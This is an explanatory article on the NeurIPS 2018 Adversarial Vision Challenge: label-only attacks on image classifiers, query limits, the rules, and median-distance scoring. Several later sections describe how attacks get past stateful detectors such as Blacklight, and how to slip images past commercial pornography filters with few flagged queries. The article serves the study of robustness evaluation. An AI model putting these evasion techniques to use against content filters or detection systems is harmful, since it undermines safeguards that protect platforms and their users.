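# The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge: Tracks, Threat Model and Scoring

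## Why the challenge was created and who ran it

The Adversarial Vision Challenge was a 2018 competition between image classifiers and programs that try to fool them. It had one track for robust models and two for attacks, and the organizers ran research teams' entries against each other from July to November. Wieland Brendel of the University of Tübingen led the contest, which was part of the official programme of NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS.

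The organizers set out their plan for the contest in a proposal, which they updated in August 2018, and later described how they ran it in the results chapter, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020).

### Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that recognizes a tiger cat in a photograph but labels the photograph a bus after small changes to its pixel values. The difference between the changed image and the original is called the perturbation, and people often cannot see it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is harder.

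*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) formally defines a changed image x′ as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, D is a measure of distance and ε is a small limit. One way to measure robustness is to fix ε and see how badly the model does on the worst image within that limit. Another is to find the distance from each original image to its nearest adversarial example and take the average or median over many images. The challenge organizers chose the median distance.

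Both measures concern the worst case, which is usually intractable to compute exactly, so researchers run attacks and use the best result as an estimate. This estimate can overstate a model's robustness but never understate it. If an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 3, the nearest one is at most 3 away. Failing to find one proves very little, since a better attack might have succeeded.

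The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can learn about the model. An attacker with white-box access, or full access to the model's internals, can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the model's error and how quickly the error would rise. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the error. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time.

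Some systems hide their internals but return confidence scores, such as a probability for each label. An attacker can then estimate the gradient by altering the image slightly and recording how the scores change.

An attacker can attempt a transfer attack without querying the target model, that is, without sending it images to obtain their labels. The attacker trains a surrogate model, builds adversarial examples with full access to it, and tries them on the target. This works because different models often make the same mistakes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that between a few percent and almost 100 percent of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the models and the data.

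A decision-based attack sees only the label a model predicts. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in a 2017 paper, starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. At each step it tries a small random move followed by a small move towards the original photograph, and it keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. It thus follows the border between right and wrong labels towards the nearest adversarial example it can find. On ResNet-50, a standard network for the large image collection ImageNet, Brendel and colleagues measured a median squared perturbation of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini-Wagner attack, two leading gradient attacks. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore come close to one with full access to the model, if the model will answer enough queries. One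 aim of the challenge was to reduce the number of queries needed.

### The case for a two-player contest

The organizers were responding to slow progress in their own field. Researchers had published many defenses, but Brendel and colleagues judged in the results chapter that models for complex visual tasks had become little more robust. They blamed the way robustness was evaluated, since a model can look robust merely because its designers' attacks on it failed, and most attacks fail for trivial reasons.

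They name gradient masking as the reason, which means that a model's gradients are useless to attackers but the model is no more robust. For instance, a designer can replace smooth units in a network with hard thresholds, so that the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow, but the border between the labels has hardly moved and the adversarial examples are still where they were.

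Nicolas Papernot, later one of the organizers, and his co-authors had demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). A model trained to resist small perturbations misclassified up to 71.25 percent of the adversarial examples they created with a substitute model. The same attack failed when the training covered perturbations twice as large, so that defense had done more than hide the gradient.

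The problem was common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, another large machine learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on the attacker that each defense's designers had set. Their methods were often simple. Several defenses cleaned up the image before classifying it, using an operation that has no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the researchers ran the cleaning step as usual but computed the gradient as if it had changed nothing. This gave only an approximate gradient, but it was accurate enough for the attack to succeed over many iterations.

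Athalye and colleagues also note that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that none exists. Testing against a fixed list of attacks can't show this, because a new defense may stop every attack on the list and still fail against the next one. The organizers compared the problem to cryptography, where people trust a cipher after experts have studied that particular cipher and failed to break it. They wanted image classifiers to be tested the same way, so they designed a two-sided game in which attacks would query individual models and adapt to them, and defenders would respond to the attacks, over a period of months.

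The comparison is sound about adaptation but weaker about secrecy, because the challenge gave attacks only the models' predicted labels. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883 and requires a system to stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Four of the organizers (Brendel, Rauber, Papernot and Alexey Kurakin) endorsed the principle for machine learning a few months after the contest, as co-authors of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Carlini and colleagues add in the same paper that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against attackers with less access, "but not the other way around."

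The organizers reply that gradients and scores are so easy to mask that they rarely help an attacker. This is a fair answer for ready-made gradient attacks, but it is less convincing for attackers like Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who used full access to find out how the masking worked and then got around it. A model could do well in a label-only contest and still be fooled by an attacker who has its weights.

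Limiting attackers to labels makes more sense as a matter of security. Brendel and colleagues concede that existing attacks had posed only a limited threat to deployed systems, because these seldom reveal gradients or confidence scores. Label-only attacks need neither. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge had already run one, the Boundary Attack, on two commercial Clarifai models that recognize brands and celebrities. The organizers' standard example of a system at risk was the autonomous car. This is probably not the best example, since real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, as Carlini and colleagues remark. The results chapter also mentions filters for pornographic images, which people have a clearer motive to evade.

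The organizers also had a scientific motive. Perturbations that people barely notice can ruin a network's accuracy, and the organizers took this as a sign that networks rely on different features of an image than people do. The design of the challenge follows the security motive, since what a deployed system reveals hardly matters for the scientific question and white-box tests would serve at least as well.

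### Two earlier contests

Members of the team had already run two competitions of this kind, and they designed the new one around what each had lacked.

Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio organized the first such competition for Google Brain at NIPS 2017, on Kaggle. Their reasoning was much the same as for the later challenge: researchers learn little by testing a defense only against attacks they chose themselves, and a contest between independent teams, though no substitute for a proof, comes closer to real conditions. The 2017 competition also had a defense track and two attack tracks, but attacks could not query the defenses. Each attack received a batch of images and a limit on how far it could change any pixel, between 4 and 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. It returned altered images, and the organizers then ran every defense on them. Every attack was therefore a transfer attack,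 and had to produce images that would fool as many unknown models as possible.

The organizers of the 2018 challenge saw this as the flaw, because resisting generic images is much easier than resisting an attack on one's own model. The 2017 results support this view. The winning defense labeled 95.3 percent of the altered images correctly on average over all attacks, but only 11.8 percent against the attack that was most effective against it. The best worst-case figure in the field was 53.6 percent, from the entry in 24th place. The winner used a network that removes noise from the image before classification, and Kurakin and colleagues note that others had broken defenses of this kind once the attacker knew about them. Cihang Xie's team came second, with 92.4 percent, by applying random changes to each image. Athalye and colleagues attacked the version of that idea that Xie's team presented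 at ICLR, using white-box access, and reduced its accuracy to zero.

The same figures are also evidence against the organizers' claim, in the results chapter, that ensemble adversarial training defends effectively against transfer attacks. This method trains a model on adversarial examples from several other models. Google Brain had supplied such a model as a baseline in 2017, and it averaged 77.3 percent but dropped to 1.9 percent against its worst opponent.

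Brendel, Rauber and Matthias Bethge had started the second contest, the Robust Vision Benchmark, in August 2017, with no closing date. Anyone could submit a model, and the benchmark ran a large set of attacks against it, including attacks that other participants had submitted. Unlike in the Google Brain contest, the attacks could query the model directly, and they received both confidence scores and gradients. The organizers did not consider this a realistic security scenario, since real attackers rarely have so much information.

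Brendel and colleagues place the Adversarial Vision Challenge between the two. Attacks could query each model directly, as in the Robust Vision Benchmark, but they received only a label and were limited to a fixed number of queries per image.

### Organizers, sponsors and dates

The challenge was one of eight competitions that the conference chose from 21 proposals, according to the official list by NIPS (2018). Bethge's laboratory in Tübingen did most of the work. Brendel coordinated the project, designed the competition and oversaw the evaluation. Jonas Rauber, a doctoral student of Bethge's, supplied baseline entries and helped participants. Behar Veliqi, a software engineer, worked on the system that received and tested the entries. Bethge supervised the project.

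Kurakin, of Google Brain, brought experience from the 2017 contest. He was to provide test images and baselines and advise on the design. Papernot, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University and an intern at Google Brain, also advised on the design and helped publicize the challenge. Sharada Mohanty and Marcel Salathé of EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, had founded crowdAI, the platform that hosted the challenge. Mohanty designed and built the submission and evaluation system with Veliqi, and Salathé advised. The results chapter also lists Florian Laurent of EPFL.

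Several of these people had written attacks or defenses that entrants were likely to use or face. The rules therefore allowed staff of Bethge's laboratory and Google Brain to compete but not to win prizes.

Amazon gave $65,000 worth of cloud computing, which the organizers needed because they ran every entry themselves. Paperspace, a cloud computing company, provided the prizes. According to the contest page, AIcrowd's *Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018), these were to be $15,000 in computing credits, with $250 for each of the top twenty teams in each track as of September 28, five weeks before the contest closed.

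The organizers announced the challenge and its rules on April 20, 2018. The conference had listed a start date of July 2, and the contest page had tentatively given June 25, but the contest opened on July 18, the same day participants received the development kit.

| | Listing by NIPS | Tentative dates from AIcrowd | Actual dates from Brendel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2 | June 25 | July 18 |
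| End of submissions | October 10 | November 1 | November 1 |
| Results | not given | November 15 | November 9 |

Entrants lost little from the delay because the final deadline was three weeks later than the one in the conference's list. They had fifteen weeks in total, and the organizers took eight days to complete the final evaluation. The programme of NeurIPS (2018) listed a session on the challenge for December 7. Aleksander Madry, who researches adversarial robustness, opened it with a talk about attacks on models whose internals are hidden. The organizers then spent ten minutes presenting the results, and five of the leading teams explained their methods.

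## What attackers and defenders were allowed to do

Teams could enter any or all of the three tracks. Attackers looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would fool a model, and defenders tried to build models that only larger changes would fool. The organizers measured the size of a change by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences between the original and altered images.

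| Track | What the entry received | What it returned | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | A photograph, its correct label and access to a model | An altered photograph that the model labels wrongly | The smallest possible L2 distance from the original |
| Targeted attack | A photograph, a target label and access to a model | An altered photograph to which the model gives the target label | The smallest possible L2 distance from the original |
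| Robust model | One image at a time | One label | The largest possible L2 distance between each photograph and its nearest known adversarial example |

In the proposal, Brendel and colleagues gave real-world examples of the attacks. An untargeted attack might keep a deployed system from recognizing a stop sign, and a targeted one might make it read a $10 cheque as $1,000,000. The only use they named for robust models was safety-critical vision in general.

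The stop sign example makes untargeted attacks sound more harmful than many of them are. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues point out in *Guessing Smart* (2018) that such an attack can succeed by changing a model's label from Egyptian cat to Persian cat, which takes little change to the image and hardly deceives anyone. Brunner and Diehl entered the targeted track.

### The choice of Tiny ImageNet

The organizers expected teams to train their models on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. In the results chapter, Brendel and colleagues explain that full ImageNet takes so much computing power that it would have kept some teams out. They rejected CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, because its 32 × 32 pixel images are so small that even people often struggle to recognize them. That is a serious drawback here, since a label can be called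 wrong only if people can tell which one is right.

Tiny ImageNet's small images made the attackers' search easier than it would be on ordinary photographs. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels in three colors, or 12,288 numbers, while ResNet-50 normally takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A trial-and-error attack has far fewer directions to try on the smaller images, so query counts from the challenge probably don't apply to larger ones.

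### One attack, step by step

The organizers ran each attack against one model at a time, on an isolated network where the two programs could communicate only with each other, through a restricted HTTP interface. The development kit, bethgelab's *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*, sets out the sequence. The attack program reads a photograph and its label, or a target label in the targeted track. It then sends the model any image with pixel values between 0 and 255 and receives the predicted class as a whole number from 0 to 199. It can do this up to 1,000 times per photograph, after which the interface returns an error. Finally, the program stores the best adversarial example it has found and moves on to the next photograph.

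An untargeted attack that uses only whether each label is right or wrong gets at most 1,000 bits of information from 1,000 queries. That is very little for searching a space of 12,288 dimensions, so the attack needs to start with good prior information about which perturbations are likely to work.

The Boundary Attack, which the organizers supplied as a sample attack, explores at random. In the targeted track, it starts from a real picture of the target class instead of random noise. It scales each random move to a set fraction of the current distance from the original photograph, then adjusts the image to keep that distance the same. The attack tries a short move towards the photograph only if the image's label still suits the attacker.

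The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. If the border between right and wrong labels is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the image misclassified. When far fewer do, the attack shortens the step. The border usually gets flatter as the image approaches the original, so the steps towards the original shrink too, and the attack ends when their length is nearly zero.

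Each of these trials uses a query, and many don't improve the attack. In their 2017 paper on the attack, Brendel and colleagues reported that it needed an average of 1.2 million predictions per image on ResNet-50, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. They add that far fewer are enough if the perturbation only has to be hard to see. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, ten times the challenge's limit, the image looked clearly like a cat, though the model still labeled it a Dalmatian.

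Brunner and colleagues tested the attack with fewer queries. On full ImageNet, 3 percent of its targeted attempts came close enough to the original image to count as successes after 1,000 queries, and 33 percent did after 15,000. Against the five best models in the challenge, the median L2 distance after 1,000 queries was 20.2, and the starting picture was still plainly visible. Part of the difficulty was that the attack tunes its step lengths using success rates, which are very noisy in a short run, so Brunner and colleagues used a simpler method. They then reduced the median to 9.5 by using smoother noise and adding gradients from surrogate models.

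### The rules and their purpose

The rules changed little between the proposal and the contest. Those listed on the contest page, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), match both the proposal and the results chapter.

Models had to be stateless, meaning they had to label each image without regard to earlier ones. The organizers wanted to stop models from memorizing the original photographs. An attack may well send the original early on, followed by hundreds of altered copies. A model with a memory could store the original and give the same label to every later image that resembled it, so it would look robust without being any better at recognizing objects. In the proposal, Brendel and colleagues planned to test whether a model's answers depended on the order of the queries. They repeat the rule in the results chapter but do not mention the test.

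Models also had to be deterministic, always giving the same image the same label. The organizers give no reason for this rule, but they note that noise inside a model is enough to defeat most existing attacks. Random labels near the decision boundary would disrupt an attack that relies on single labels, and an image that fooled the model during the search might not fool it during scoring. Fixed noise was allowed, and one of the organizers' sample models used it.

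Defenders gained nothing by having their model refuse to answer. If a model returned an error for a valid image, the organizers counted the image as an adversarial example.

Each model had 40 milliseconds per image on a K80, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU). The organizers set this limit because of their budget. In the results chapter, Brendel and colleagues give an example with 100 attacks, 100 models, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image. At 40 milliseconds each, those 2 billion queries would occupy one GPU for up to 925 days. The organizers used elimination rounds to reduce this total, but slower models would still have raised the cost in proportion. As a side effect, the limit prevented defenders from simply combining a large number of networks.

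Attacks had 900 seconds for a batch of ten images, or 90 seconds per image. If the model took its full 40 milliseconds every time, 1,000 queries used 40 seconds. That left 50 seconds, or 50 milliseconds per query, for the attack's own calculations, minus the time spent on messages. This was enough to do some work on a surrogate model between queries. Neither limit included setup, and each program had up to 100 seconds for that.

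Teams had to release their code as open source to be eligible for the final scoring. The proposal gives reproducibility as the reason, with the code becoming public at the end. Anyone could then attack the models with white-box access, which the contest had ruled out. The organizers had planned to accept one submission per track per day but accepted five, which gave attackers and defenders more chances to adapt.

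### How realistic the threat model was

Attacks on real systems can succeed within a limit of 1,000 queries. Brunner and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, and needed 346 queries to make it label a photograph of a person as a bear. With exactly 1,000, they removed every mention of pedestrians from its description of a street. Both perturbations were visible, but the researchers judged them small enough to get past an unsuspecting viewer. The service returned more information than the challenge did, giving several labels per image along with confidence scores. The attack ignored the scores but checked the whole list of labels.

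The combination of a query limit and a model without memory is harder to find in practice. An attacker who owns the device that runs the model, such as a phone or a car, can usually query it unobserved, but can also make more than 1,000 queries. An online service can impose a limit, but to do so it must keep track of who has asked what, which also lets it look for suspicious patterns.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed doing this. They objected that earlier work had tacitly assumed that a defense must judge each image separately. Their detector stores each user's queries in a compressed form that places similar-looking images close together. It flags a query whose average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries is too small, and the service then closes the account. On CIFAR-10 the Boundary Attack still succeeded every time,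 but it took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections, so an attacker would have lost 288 accounts to produce a single adversarial example. At that rate of about one detection per 51 queries, an attacker who used the challenge's full query limit would have lost about 20 accounts per image.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the detector cannot identify transfer attacks, which need no queries. Attackers could also evade it by opening new accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a system that computes a fingerprint of every incoming image, searches for near matches across all accounts, and rejects queries that are too similar. No attack succeeded in its designers' tests.

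But attackers can learn from each rejection. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues used rejections to work out how different two queries had to be to avoid rejection, then spaced their queries accordingly. The best of their adapted attacks succeeded almost every time against each of four stateful defenses, including Blacklight and the detector by Chen and colleagues.

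Defenders have since countered some of these adapted attacks. The detector in *AdvQDet* (2024) caught them within three queries on average and let none succeed. *Mind the Gap* proposes watching how an attacker's queries change from one to the next. Attacks have also improved, and a randomized one in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) got past Blacklight without a single detection.

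A service could catch more attacks by flagging more queries, but it would also flag more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attacks such a defense can detect at a given rate of false alarms. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found that most of Blacklight's false alarms came from surveillance camera stills, which resemble one another much as an attack's queries do.

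Their own detector therefore adds a second check. It tests whether the model's confidence on each image in a run of similar images depends on its confidence on earlier ones, as happens when an attack bases every query on the previous answers. On ImageNet it detected nearly all the attack queries, with an average false alarm rate of 6 percent, compared with 42 percent for Blacklight at its default settings. It needed about 45 queries on average to identify an attack, well within a limit of 1,000. It also withstood the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues. But the work dates from June 2026, so other researchers have had little time to try to break it, and given what happened to Blacklight, it is too early to rely on it.

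The stateless rule excluded stateful defenses, which are a legitimate approach but have a poor record against attackers who adapt. The organizers still had good reason for the rule, and there is another they do not mention. Every query in the challenge came from an attack, so a model could have treated all similar images as hostile without being penalized for false alarms. A real service that did this would lose customers. To test stateful defenses fairly, the organizers would have had to mix in ordinary traffic and penalize models for disrupting it.

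The challenge also charged the same price for every query. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that real attackers seldom face such a flat rate. Someone who wants to get a pornographic image past a filter pays little for uploads that the filter accepts, but risks losing an account with each one it flags. They write the total cost as

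cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook, for instance, let users upload 1,000 photographs to an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

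The Boundary Attack does badly by this measure. In a test on ImageNet, 84 percent of its queries returned the label the attacker wanted to avoid. At that rate, with seven violations per account, 1,000 queries would use up about 120 accounts.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to avoid flagged queries. Many attacks measure the distance to the border in some direction by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and about half of these queries are flagged. The new versions approach the border in small steps from the safe side and stop at the first flagged query. Against a commercial filter for pornographic images, one redesigned attack needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. The original version needed 225, of which 172 were flagged. Under Facebook's rule, an attacker would need about 12 accounts for the new version instead of 25.

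That attack limits the largest change to any single pixel. For L2 distance, the measure used in the challenge, reducing flagged queries required a much larger increase in total queries. The stealthiest version cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 compared with HopSkipJump, an efficient successor to the Boundary Attack, but the stealthy L2 attacks made 350 to 1,400 times as many queries in total. HopSkipJump had needed about 1,750 queries on ImageNet, so the stealthy version would have far exceeded the challenge's limit. The rules rewarded attackers for using few queries even where a real attacker might prefer to send many harmless ones.

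## How entries were scored and ranked

Each run of an attack against a model produced one distance per photograph. The organizers combined thousands of these distances into a single score for each entry, using the median for both models and attacks. Brendel and colleagues give the same formulas in the proposal and the results chapter.

### The two formulas

Let S be the set of test photographs, and let A₅ and M₅ be the five best attacks and the five best models at the time. If attack a alters photograph s to fool model m, the distance d_a(s, m) is the L2 distance between s and the altered image. The scores are

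ModelScore(m) = median over s in S of [ min over a in A₅ of d_a(s, m) ]

AttackScore(a) = median over s in S and m in M₅ of d_a(s, m).

Defenders wanted a high score and attackers a low one. A model's score counted only the attack that came closest to the original for each photograph. An attack's score pooled its distances from the originals across all five models, giving 1,000 distances for a set of 200 photographs.

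When an attack failed, the organizers recorded the distance from the photograph to a uniform grey image, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*. The same rule appears in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)*. Suppose that this distance is 28 for some photograph, and that two attacks run against one model on three photographs:

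| Photograph | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 28 (failed) | 28 (failed) | 28 |
| Median | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The model scores 1.2, lower than either attack's score, because each attack did better on a different photograph. With a mean instead of a median, the model would score about 10, nearly all of it from the penalty on the third photograph. Brendel and colleagues chose the median to keep such outliers from determining the result.

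The median also makes the exact size of the penalty unimportant as long as fewer than half the attempts fail. This helps because an attack can score worse than the grey image, which the rules call the worst case. Two unrelated photographs that are each 28 away from grey are typically about 40 away from each other, so a targeted attack that simply returned an ordinary picture of the target class could record a larger distance than one that returned nothing.

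Because the score was a median of distances pooled across all five models, an attack could fail on every photograph against two of them and still score well. Those failures would make up only 40 percent of its distances, so the median would stay small if the attack had small distances on most of the photographs for the other three models. The organizers wanted attacks that work against a wide range of defenses, and a separate median for each model would have tested that more strictly.

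### What a score means in pixels

The organizers divided all pixel values by 255 before calculating distances, according to bethgelab's development kit. Dividing a score by about 111 (the square root of the 12,288 values in an image) and multiplying by 255 gives the typical change per color value on the 0–255 scale.

The leading entry on the untargeted leaderboard scored 1.600, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 3.7 steps out of 255. Because this is an average, an attack could change some pixels much more and leave others alone. Brunner and colleagues measured a median of 20.2, or about 46 steps, for the unmodified Boundary Attack in the targeted track. They also tried a very crude untargeted attack that added random noise and kept reducing its strength. It scored 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with smooth noise, or about 26 and 10 steps.

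### Photographs that a model already gets wrong

Neither the proposal nor the results chapter explains how the organizers scored an unaltered photograph that a model mislabels. They almost certainly counted it as a distance of zero, because the task was to find the closest image that the model gets wrong, which in this case is the original.

The organizers' other work also suggests that images a model already misclassified counted as zero. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) used the same median distance and counted such images as zero. Three of the four researchers on that paper, Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, also organized the challenge. The development kit required models to run through Foolbox, the Tübingen group's software for testing robustness. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, which describes a later version, if a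 model already mislabels a photograph, the software returns the original with distance 0 without running an attack.

If a photograph that the model mislabels before any attack counts as a distance of zero, the model score rewards ordinary accuracy as well as robustness. A model that mislabels more than half of the unaltered photographs scores zero, however well it resists attacks on the rest. At 80 percent accuracy, a fifth of the distances are zero, and the median distance is the 37.5th percentile among correctly labeled photographs. At 60 percent accuracy, it is about the 17th percentile, so the score depends on photographs that are much easier to attack. This mattered to defenders because adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, usually makes it less accurate on normal images.

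Counting images that a model misclassifies without any attack as zero is reasonable, since the model is hardly robust on them. But it means two models with the same score may have quite different strengths.

### Choosing the top five

The two scores depended on each other because the organizers scored models against the five best attacks and attacks against the five best models. They started with their own sample entries as opponents and replaced these as better entries arrived. Between updates, they tested each new submission against the current top five opponents on 200 validation images.

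To choose a new top five, the organizers stopped accepting submissions and ran a knockout competition. In the first round, every attack was tested against every model on ten photographs, and the better half of the attacks and the better half of the models advanced. The second round used 20 photographs and again eliminated half. This continued until ten models and ten attacks were left, which were then tested against each other on 200 secret photographs. The organizers then rescored all submissions against the new top five and updated the leaderboards.

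Brendel and colleagues write that the final evaluation followed the same procedure as the earlier ones. In that case, most entries were never tested against each other on the full set of photographs. They are therefore not quite right to say that the circularity left the final ranking unaffected because they ran all models against all attacks at that stage.

Even a complete table of results would not always determine which entries are best. With two models and two attacks, the ranking could be circular if each entry were scored only against the top-ranked opponent. For example, attack A might beat only model 1, and attack B only model 2. If attack A ranks first, model 2 is the best model. But attack B is then the best attack, which makes model 1 the best model and attack A the best attack again. Such a loop is less likely with five opponents on each side, but the organizers do not explain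 how they would have resolved one.

The first knockout round was also a rough test of models. A model that labels 60 percent of unaltered photographs correctly has about a one in six chance of getting at least six of ten random photographs wrong, which would give it a score of zero. All models faced the same ten photographs, so a difficult set would have hurt many of them at once, but a good model could still have been eliminated by bad luck. This was less likely to happen to an attack at this stage because each one was tested on many models.

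### The computing bill

In the organizers' example with 100 attacks and 100 models, the knockout reduced the computing time from 925 GPU-days to at most 82. The rounds they describe account for most of those 82 days:

| Round | Attacks × models | Photographs | Queries | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 × 100 | 10 | 100 million | 46.3 |
| Second | 50 × 50 | 20 | 50 million | 23.1 |
| Last | 10 × 10 | 200 | 20 million | 9.3 |
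| Total | | | 170 million | 78.7 |

The second round leaves 25 entries on each side, not ten, so there must have been at least one more round before the last. A round of 25 against 25 on ten photographs would add 2.9 days and bring the total to 81.6, which rounds to 82. The organizers give no details of such a round, so this is a guess.

Their maximum of 82 GPU-days leaves out the rescoring of all submissions after each knockout. With 100 entries on each side, rescoring means 975 pairings on 200 photographs, or about 90 GPU-days, which is more than the knockout itself. The figure also excludes the attacks' own computing time, which the time limits allowed to exceed that of the models. The knockout still greatly reduced the amount of computation needed.

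### How the plan changed

Brendel and colleagues wrote in several places in their proposal that the top five would be updated every two weeks, but wrote "every four weeks" when describing the procedure. They probably meant two weeks, since AIcrowd told entrants the same and the organizers planned eight sets of images for a contest of about seventeen weeks. The organizers updated the top five only twice before the final evaluation, and each update stopped submissions for 72 hours instead of the planned 48.

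Attackers and defenders therefore had fewer new opponents to adapt to than the organizers had intended. But at five submissions a day over fifteen weeks, a team could have tested more than 500 versions of an entry on the same 200 validation images. It could have tuned the entry to those images, which is a good reason to have used different, secret images for the final ranking.

The organizers' figures for the number of secret test images conflict. They released 500 images for development, as planned, and had planned another 4,500 for testing, with 500 for each of eight intermediate evaluations and 500 for the final one. In the results chapter they report only 600 test images, but they also describe two intermediate evaluations with 200 different images each and a final one with 500 previously unused images, which makes at least 900. Three sets of 200 would match the total of 600, and Brunner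 and colleagues, who took part, describe the final attack score as a median over 200 images. The figure of 500 for the final evaluation may be left over from the proposal, but the organizers have not confirmed this.

The sources are also inconsistent about which attacks were used to score models. The formal definition in both documents covers targeted and untargeted attacks, but Brendel and colleagues write in their account of the results that the robust model track measured robustness against untargeted attacks, and that the models faced the five winners of the untargeted track. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), by the winning defenders, describes the same arrangement. The difference probably had little effect on the scores. A targeted adversarial example also counts as an untargeted one, but it usually needs a larger change, so it would seldom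 have been the closest to the original image.

The winners' paper reports mean distances, not medians. Its figures should not be read as official scores.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the median distance

The main advantage of this measure is that nobody has to decide in advance how large a perturbation may be. Other contests set such a limit, including Google Brain's in 2017 and the one described in *CAAD 2018* (2018).

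The choice of limit can decide which model ranks higher. Schott and colleagues compared their model with one from Madry's group on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Madry's group had trained its model for a limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. At that limit, Madry's model kept 88 percent accuracy and Schott's kept 77 percent. At a limit of 0.35, Schott's model would have been well ahead. The median distances, which need no limit, were 0.34 for Madry's model and 0.44 for Schott's.

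A median distance is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it, and the error can be large. Madry's group had reported a median L2 distance of more than 5 for their MNIST model, and Schott and colleagues lowered that figure to 1.4 with the Boundary Attack. The challenge also limited the number of queries each attack could make, which made it more likely that the scores were too high.

A model's score in the challenge depends on both the model and the five attacks used against it, so it would change if one of those attacks were replaced. Scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, since a model's score could drop without any change to its code. Attack scores have the same weakness, because an attack's score gets worse when the top five models improve.

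The median also hides how badly a model does on its weakest images. Suppose one model misclassifies 49 of 100 photographs with no change, and fooling it on the other 51 takes a distance of 3.0. Fooling a second model takes a distance of 2.9 on every photograph. The first model wins with a median of 3.0 against 2.9, but almost anyone would prefer the second for a real system, because an attacker who can choose the image will choose an easy one. The organizers could have reported a lower percentile next to the median, such as the distance that 90 percent of photographs exceed, without extra computation.

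The challenge measured only L2 distance, and a model that is robust by one measure may not be robust by another. In tests by Schott and colleagues, Madry's model was far more robust than an ordinary network when they measured the largest change to any pixel (0.34 against 0.08), but only slightly more robust by L2 distance (1.4 against 1.1).

### Accuracy at a fixed distance: AutoAttack and RobustBench

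Researchers now mostly fix the size of the perturbation instead, attack with full access to the model, and count how many images the model still labels correctly. The best-known collection of such results is *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up to separate real progress from overestimated robustness.

The two measures are closely related because both can be read off a plot of a model's accuracy against perturbation size. RobustBench reports the accuracy at a fixed size, while the challenge measured the size at which accuracy fell to 50 percent. The best model in RobustBench's main table for CIFAR-10 labels 93.68 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 73.71 percent when an attacker may change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Since 73.71 percent is above 50 percent, the model's median distance under those attacks must be more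 than 8 steps, but the table does not show how much more.

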